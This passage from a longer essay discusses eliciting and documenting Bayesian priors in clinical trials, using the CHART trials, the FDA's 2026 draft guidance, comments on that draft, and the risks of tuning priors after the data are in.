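For the head and neck trial, nine clinicians filled in a questionnaire by dividing 100% among ranges of possible benefit. The designers expected 45% of patients on conventional treatment to be alive and free of disease after two years. The clinicians' average distribution had a median gain of 11 percentage points with CHART and an 8% probability that CHART was worse. The clinicians disagreed much more than the average shows, and two of them gave distributions that did not overlap. Spiegelhalter and colleagues published all nine distributions.

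The clinicians also said they would want a gain of 10 to 13 points before using CHART routinely. Their prior gave a 45% probability to a smaller gain and 40% to a larger one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues took this near balance as the ethical justification for assigning patients at random.

The opinions also suggested that the trial might be too small. If the gain were 15 points, as the designers had assumed, a trial with 218 deaths or recurrences would have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. Averaged over the clinicians' prior, the chance of a clear result in CHART's favor was about 60%. The monitoring committee later extended the trial to an expected 327 events, a decision it made without using the interim results, and this raised the chance to about two thirds.

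The priors most directly affected the decision about when to stop the trials. In *Monitoring of large randomised clinical trials*, Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues describe how the researchers used the clinicians' opinions to form an enthusiastic and a skeptical prior before the trials opened. At each annual meeting, the committee combined each prior with the data so far. If CHART was doing better, the members asked whether the results would persuade a skeptic that CHART was worthwhile. If there was little difference, they asked whether the results would persuade an enthusiast that it was not. Each year they decided the answer was no, and both trials continued to their planned end. A conventional rule based on p-values would probably have stopped the lung trial early.

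CHART was better than conventional treatment for lung cancer and equivalent to it for head and neck cancer, according to *Found in translation*. So the nine clinicians' median of 11 points was too optimistic. Such optimism may be a general problem among trial investigators, since Spiegelhalter and colleagues remark that investigators' opinions often resemble an enthusiastic prior built by formula.

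In the lung trial, two-year survival was 9 points higher with CHART, with a 95% interval from 3 to 15 and a p-value of 0.003. Before the trial, 11 clinicians had given a 10% chance to CHART having no survival benefit. *A nomogram for P values* shows what this implies for the clinicians and for readers who disagree with them. Under fairly general conditions, a small p-value p can't favor a real effect over no effect by more than a factor of

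1 / (−e × p × ln p)

which is about 21 for p = 0.003. The clinicians should therefore still give at least a 0.5% probability to there being no benefit. A reader who started at 50% should give at least 4.5%, and one who started at 90% should give at least 30%.

The trials show that committees can use recorded priors and find them easy to understand. It is less clear whether the patients were better off. Keeping the lung trial open gave a more precise answer that was more likely to convince skeptical doctors, but more patients received what proved to be the worse treatment.

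### What the FDA asks for

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft advice on using Bayesian methods as the main analysis in trials of drugs and biological products. The draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), recommends that companies construct and document the prior "in a systematic and transparent manner". The advice isn't binding, even in final form.

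The FDA accepts that a prior can help support a drug's approval. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a fecal transplant product that prevents repeated *Clostridioides difficile* infections, based partly on an analysis that combined a phase 3 trial with data from an earlier phase 2 trial. The FDA says companies have most often proposed such priors, which borrow information from outside the trial, for children's medicines and rare diseases, but it can consider other uses case by case.

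For a prior that borrows information, the FDA recommends the following steps:

1. Before searching for evidence, the company sets rules for which sources to include and how to combine them.
2. It reviews all the relevant evidence, including anything that casts doubt on the drug. It lists the sources it left out and gives reasons, so that reviewers can see whether it picked the favorable studies.
3. It explains how relevant each source is. Patients may have been older, for example, or standard care may have changed.
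4. It decides how much to discount the borrowed data, and reports how many patients the resulting prior is worth.
5. It puts the full prior in the trial's protocol, with the reasons for it, and sends everything to the FDA early enough for the agency to respond before the trial starts.
6. After the trial, it reports the results under other priors, any conflict between prior and data, and the code.

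In some cases, the FDA adds, the company should choose the borrowing method before it knows the results of the studies it will borrow from. This protects against a less obvious kind of selection, choosing a method because it gives more weight to a study that went well.

The FDA gives experts' opinions only a small role in setting priors. It suggests that a formal elicitation may sometimes help a company decide how much outside information to borrow, but it wants the company to consult the agency first and fix the procedure in advance. The FDA also describes the prior as a summary of evidence, so a company could not defend one just by showing that an expert sincerely held it.

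As early as 2010, the FDA told medical device companies to discuss their choice of prior with its reviewers before starting a study. In the same guidance, quoted in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011), the agency conceded that judging the "goodness" of prior information is subjective.

### Testing how a prior would perform

The FDA also recommends simulating the trial many times before it starts, to see how it would perform if the prior were wrong. The company varies the assumed effect of the drug, including no effect, and counts how often the trial reaches the right conclusion.

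For a simple trial, a formula can replace the simulation. In the earlier example, a drug trial estimates a log hazard ratio with a standard error of 0.15, where negative values mean fewer deaths. Suppose the drug passes if its probability of benefit is above 0.975. The last column of the table gives the chance of passing that someone who holds the prior would assign before the trial.

| Prior | A useless drug passes | A drug that cuts the death rate by 26% passes | Expected chance of passing |
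|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.5% | 52% | None |
| Skeptical: mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.7% | 33% | 7% |
| Enthusiastic: mean −0.3, standard deviation 0.2 | 9% | 75% | 66% |
| Confident: mean −0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 83% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Half confident, half vague (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 13% | 81% | 60% |

Anyone can read the confident prior in a protocol, but its consequences are much clearer from the table. The prior alone already satisfies the rule for passing, so the trial would hardly matter. The FDA warns that this can happen in children's trials if a company uses adult results without discounting them.

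The last row uses one of the FDA's suggested remedies, a mixture of the informative prior and a vague one, which gives the borrowed data less weight if the new data conflict with them. This cuts the chance of passing a useless drug from 83% to 13%, while a good drug still passes 81% of the time.

The expected chance of passing is a useful check on a company that might shape its prior to get approval. According to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), regulators recommend that this chance not be too high, and they decide case by case how high is too high.

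Statisticians disagree about which of these numbers should matter. In conventional trials, the FDA almost always wants a useless drug to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The draft lets companies adjust a Bayesian rule to meet that limit or, if the agency agrees, show instead how often the trial's conclusions would be correct under a range of plausible priors. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that most successful Bayesian submissions so far have kept to the conventional limit.

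Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advises the FDA, objects to tying Bayesian decisions to that limit. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, he argues that the important question is how often a positive conclusion turns out to be wrong, including when the analyst's prior differs from the reviewer's. Suppose a company uses the enthusiastic prior from the table. Under that prior, only about 0.4% of the drugs that pass would be useless or harmful, compared with nearly 6% for a reviewer using the skeptical prior. The reviewer can see from this comparison how much the disagreement matters, but only because the company has disclosed its prior.

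### Comments on the draft

The FDA invited comments until March 13, 2026. Penn still described the document as a draft in September, and the FDA does not appear to have published a final version since.

Cancer researchers and drug companies mostly welcomed the FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods. In its comment letter, the American Association for Cancer Research called it an important step toward clarity and consistency (AACR, 2026). But several groups objected to the amount of documentation, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) argued that vague priors need less justification, and that asking for so much detail could discourage companies from using them. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization said that companies might avoid Bayesian methods altogether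 if they had to document them more heavily than conventional ones.

The complaint about vague priors has some merit, since they usually matter little when a trial is large. But the FDA gives a reason for checking them too. If the data contain little information about a quantity, a prior that seems vague may put weight on values everyone knows are unlikely, and it can then greatly affect the estimate.

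The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that companies can't always hand over raw data, complete datasets or algorithms. This is a serious obstacle to openness because a reviewer without the data can read about a prior but may not be able to test its effect.

The American Academy of Pediatrics worried about which data companies would borrow, and asked the FDA not to treat children as a single group, because adult data may be relevant to a 15-year-old but much less so to a small child. This distinction could change a prior a great deal, and a reader who didn't know the medicine couldn't find it by running statistical checks on the prior's documentation.

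Oke (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, warning that biases in a prior carry over into the results. Oke wants detailed justifications based on published research rather than a single expert's opinion, along with an analysis that leaves out informative priors. Oke also thinks Bayesian analyses should only supplement conventional ones. The neutron trial supports relying on research over opinion, since the earlier trials predicted its result better than the experts did. But it is only one case, and a new drug for a rare disease may have no earlier trials.

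### Ordinary research papers

The FDA can ask for code, question the company and refuse approval, while readers of a journal article can rely only on what the paper contains.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, is an example of partial openness. Its supplement lists every prior in its Bayesian models. It also discloses that these models, which organize the main text, were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to them before seeing the data. They had preregistered a set of conventional regressions instead. One paper can't show how common such partial openness is.

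The study's prior for each treatment effect is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 points. The supplement warns that a difference between two effects has a wider prior, with a standard deviation of 28.3. The Bayes factor in favor of "no difference" is the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero, so it depends on the prior's width. If the estimated difference is 0 with a standard error of 2, the Bayes factor is 10 with a prior standard deviation of 20 and 14 with 28.3. A reader who expected differences of only about 5 points would use a standard deviation of 5 and get 2.7, which is weak evidence. Readers can make this substitution themselves because the paper reports the standard deviation it used.

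Disclosing a prior does not make it right. A Bayesian meta-analysis of 22 trials concluded that vitamin E was unlikely to affect the death rate at any dose. In *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss*, Sander Greenland argues that the meta-analysis used priors that gave extra weight to models with no effect. He thinks this was unjustified, since researchers ran the trials because earlier work suggested benefits, and some dose of vitamin E must be toxic. His own analysis supported his suspicion that the priors had made the evidence for "no effect" look too strong.

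Openness worked here in that a critic found the questionable assumption and measured its influence. But this took an expert with the time to redo the analysis, and a reader who saw only the original conclusion would not have known about the problem.

Many readers can't do what Greenland did. *All About That Bayes* (2026) reports on a focus group of researchers who use Bayesian methods in software engineering. One participant named reviewers less familiar with the methods as the main barrier. PhRMA, whose members employ many statisticians, asked the FDA for visual aids and workshops to help people understand the draft. If professionals need such help, most doctors are unlikely to learn much from a page of prior distributions.

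Oke proposes translating the prior into data that readers can imagine adding to the study, then judging those data as critically as the study's own. For example, few doctors could say whether the neutron experts' prior, a normal distribution with mean 0.169 and standard deviation 0.29, is reasonable, but many could say whether they would trust an equivalent imaginary trial with 22 deaths on neutrons and 26 on photons.

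### Tuning a prior to a result

An analyst who wants a particular conclusion could look for a prior that produces it. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, disputes the belief that Bayesian methods are immune to this kind of manipulation. Classical Bayesian results on stopping rules show that the reason for ending a study doesn't affect the posterior. Giordano argues that these results have little to do with p-hacking in the usual sense of trying out analyses until one gives the desired answer.

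Openness makes crude tuning difficult. Suppose that a trial finds no difference at all between a drug and standard care. If the prior has mean benefit m and standard deviation s, and the trial's standard error is σ, the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation is

(m/s) × σ / √(s² + σ²)

Suppose a trial estimates an effect of zero and the prior is normal, with positive mean m and standard deviation s. The ratio of the posterior mean to the posterior standard deviation is then always smaller than m/s, the same ratio for the prior alone. So the prior can make such a trial meet the success rule only if it was already strong enough to meet the rule without any data. Anyone who reads the protocol can see whether the prior is that strong.

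Subtle tuning is much harder to catch. In the earlier drug trial, with an estimate of −0.30, a skeptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a probability of benefit of 0.945, and one with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.957. If the hospital's threshold is 0.95, an analyst who has seen the data can choose 0.25, accurately describe the prior as skeptical, and publish it in full. The choice of 0.25 isn't suspicious in itself, so the only sign of tuning would be a record that the analyst tried 0.2 first, or a protocol that specified 0.2.

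This is why the FDA wants the prior in the protocol. Specifying the prior in advance doesn't improve it, but it stops a company from choosing 0.25 because 0.2 failed. The company can still choose a favorable prior from the start by running the same simulations as the FDA and picking the prior with the best chance of approval. The limit on the expected chance of passing and the comparison with other priors are meant to address that.

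Skeptical priors are another safeguard, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a rule for setting them that leaves the analyst little discretion. The prior gives a 5% probability to any benefit larger than the one the trial was designed to detect. For a trial with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level, such a prior carries as much weight as data from a trial about a quarter of the planned size that found no difference between the groups. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that this approach may suit regulators in particular.

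A prior of this strength also happens to control false positives. If a committee analyzes the data five times and stops as soon as the 95% credible interval excludes zero, a skeptical prior carrying as much information as 27% of the planned trial keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. But the rule depends on the size of benefit the designers chose, and if that is unrealistically large, the prior will be too weak to represent real skepticism. The FDA says that skeptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development, though companies could consider them, for instance when several similar drugs have failed.

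### Experts who have already seen the data

Recording a prior late is a problem even if nobody is trying to cheat. On her blog, Error Statistics, Mayo cites a 2006 remark by the statistician Jim Berger that elicitation typically happens after "the expert has already seen the data". She asks whether analysts tell their experts to ignore what they know, and how a prior elicited this way could represent information separate from the data.

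Suppose the doctor who treated 10 patients gives an opinion only after seeing 7 recover. If the doctor's original belief was Beta(2,2), an honest report of their current belief is Beta(9,5). An analyst who mistakes this for a prior and updates it on the same patients gets Beta(16,8). Because each patient is counted twice, the expected success rate rises from 0.64 to 0.67 and the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.09, making the posterior too narrow.

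In principle, an analyst who knows what the expert has seen could work backwards, subtracting the 7 successes and 3 failures from Beta(9,5) to recover Beta(2,2). Senn calls this "downdating" and says it is mathematically just as good as the usual calculation. But few experts will have absorbed the data exactly as Bayes's theorem prescribes.

Deliberately revising a prior raises the same worry. Mayo quotes Lindley, who wrote in 1971 that he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. She thinks this invites people to adjust their priors until the data confirm what they wanted to believe, and she asks whether they would even have to report the change.

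The remedy is to question experts before they can know the results, as the researchers did for the neutron and CHART trials. If new evidence from other studies arrives during a long trial, Spiegelhalter and colleagues advise converting it into a likelihood and adding it openly, instead of asking the experts to revise their priors. In the bowel cancer example, adding an earlier and less favorable study lowered the skeptic's probability that the treatment was worthwhile from 35% to 22%, and anyone can check the calculation.

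Analysts can't question experts in advance when they reanalyze published data, because the best-informed experts will have read the results. Analysts can instead use a formula or earlier studies to set the prior, or report several priors and let readers choose. Under each option, the prior no longer represents what a well-informed person believed before seeing the results, as a subjectivist wanted it to.

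### Do other methods hide the same choices?

Bayesians often reply that conventional analyses involve similar judgments, made less openly. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, points out that anyone planning a conventional trial has to guess the death rate without the drug and the size of benefit to look for. These guesses come from earlier studies or clinical judgment, and the sample-size calculation treats them as known. A Bayesian who makes the same guesses has to write them down as a distribution, which others can then dispute.

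The CHART head and neck trial shows how much the assumed benefit can affect a trial's size. By the standard formula, detecting a gain of 15 points with 90% power takes about 210 events, while detecting 11 points, the clinicians' median estimate, takes about 410. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that investigators may choose an unrealistically large benefit because it reduces the number of patients they need. Choosing 15 points roughly halved the size of the trial, but a reader of a conventional report could easily miss that choice.

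The assumed benefit affects how many patients a conventional trial enrolls, but it doesn't enter the calculation of the estimate or the p-value. A prior affects the final answer directly, so people have reason to examine it more closely.

A better parallel is the sampling model, which shapes the result in both kinds of analysis. In the discussion on Error Statistics, Gelman objected to treating the model for the data as "God-given" while regarding the prior as suspect. He preferred to ask whether people may change their statistical model rather than whether they may change their prior. Mayo answered that frequentists don't take the model for granted either, and that they can test a claim about how the data arise in a way they can't test a claim about someone's uncertainty. She has a point about priors that only state an opinion, but her argument is weaker against the kind of prior that the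 FDA wants. A company that derives its prior from earlier trials is making a claim about how similar those trials are to the new one, and the new data can show that claim to be wrong.
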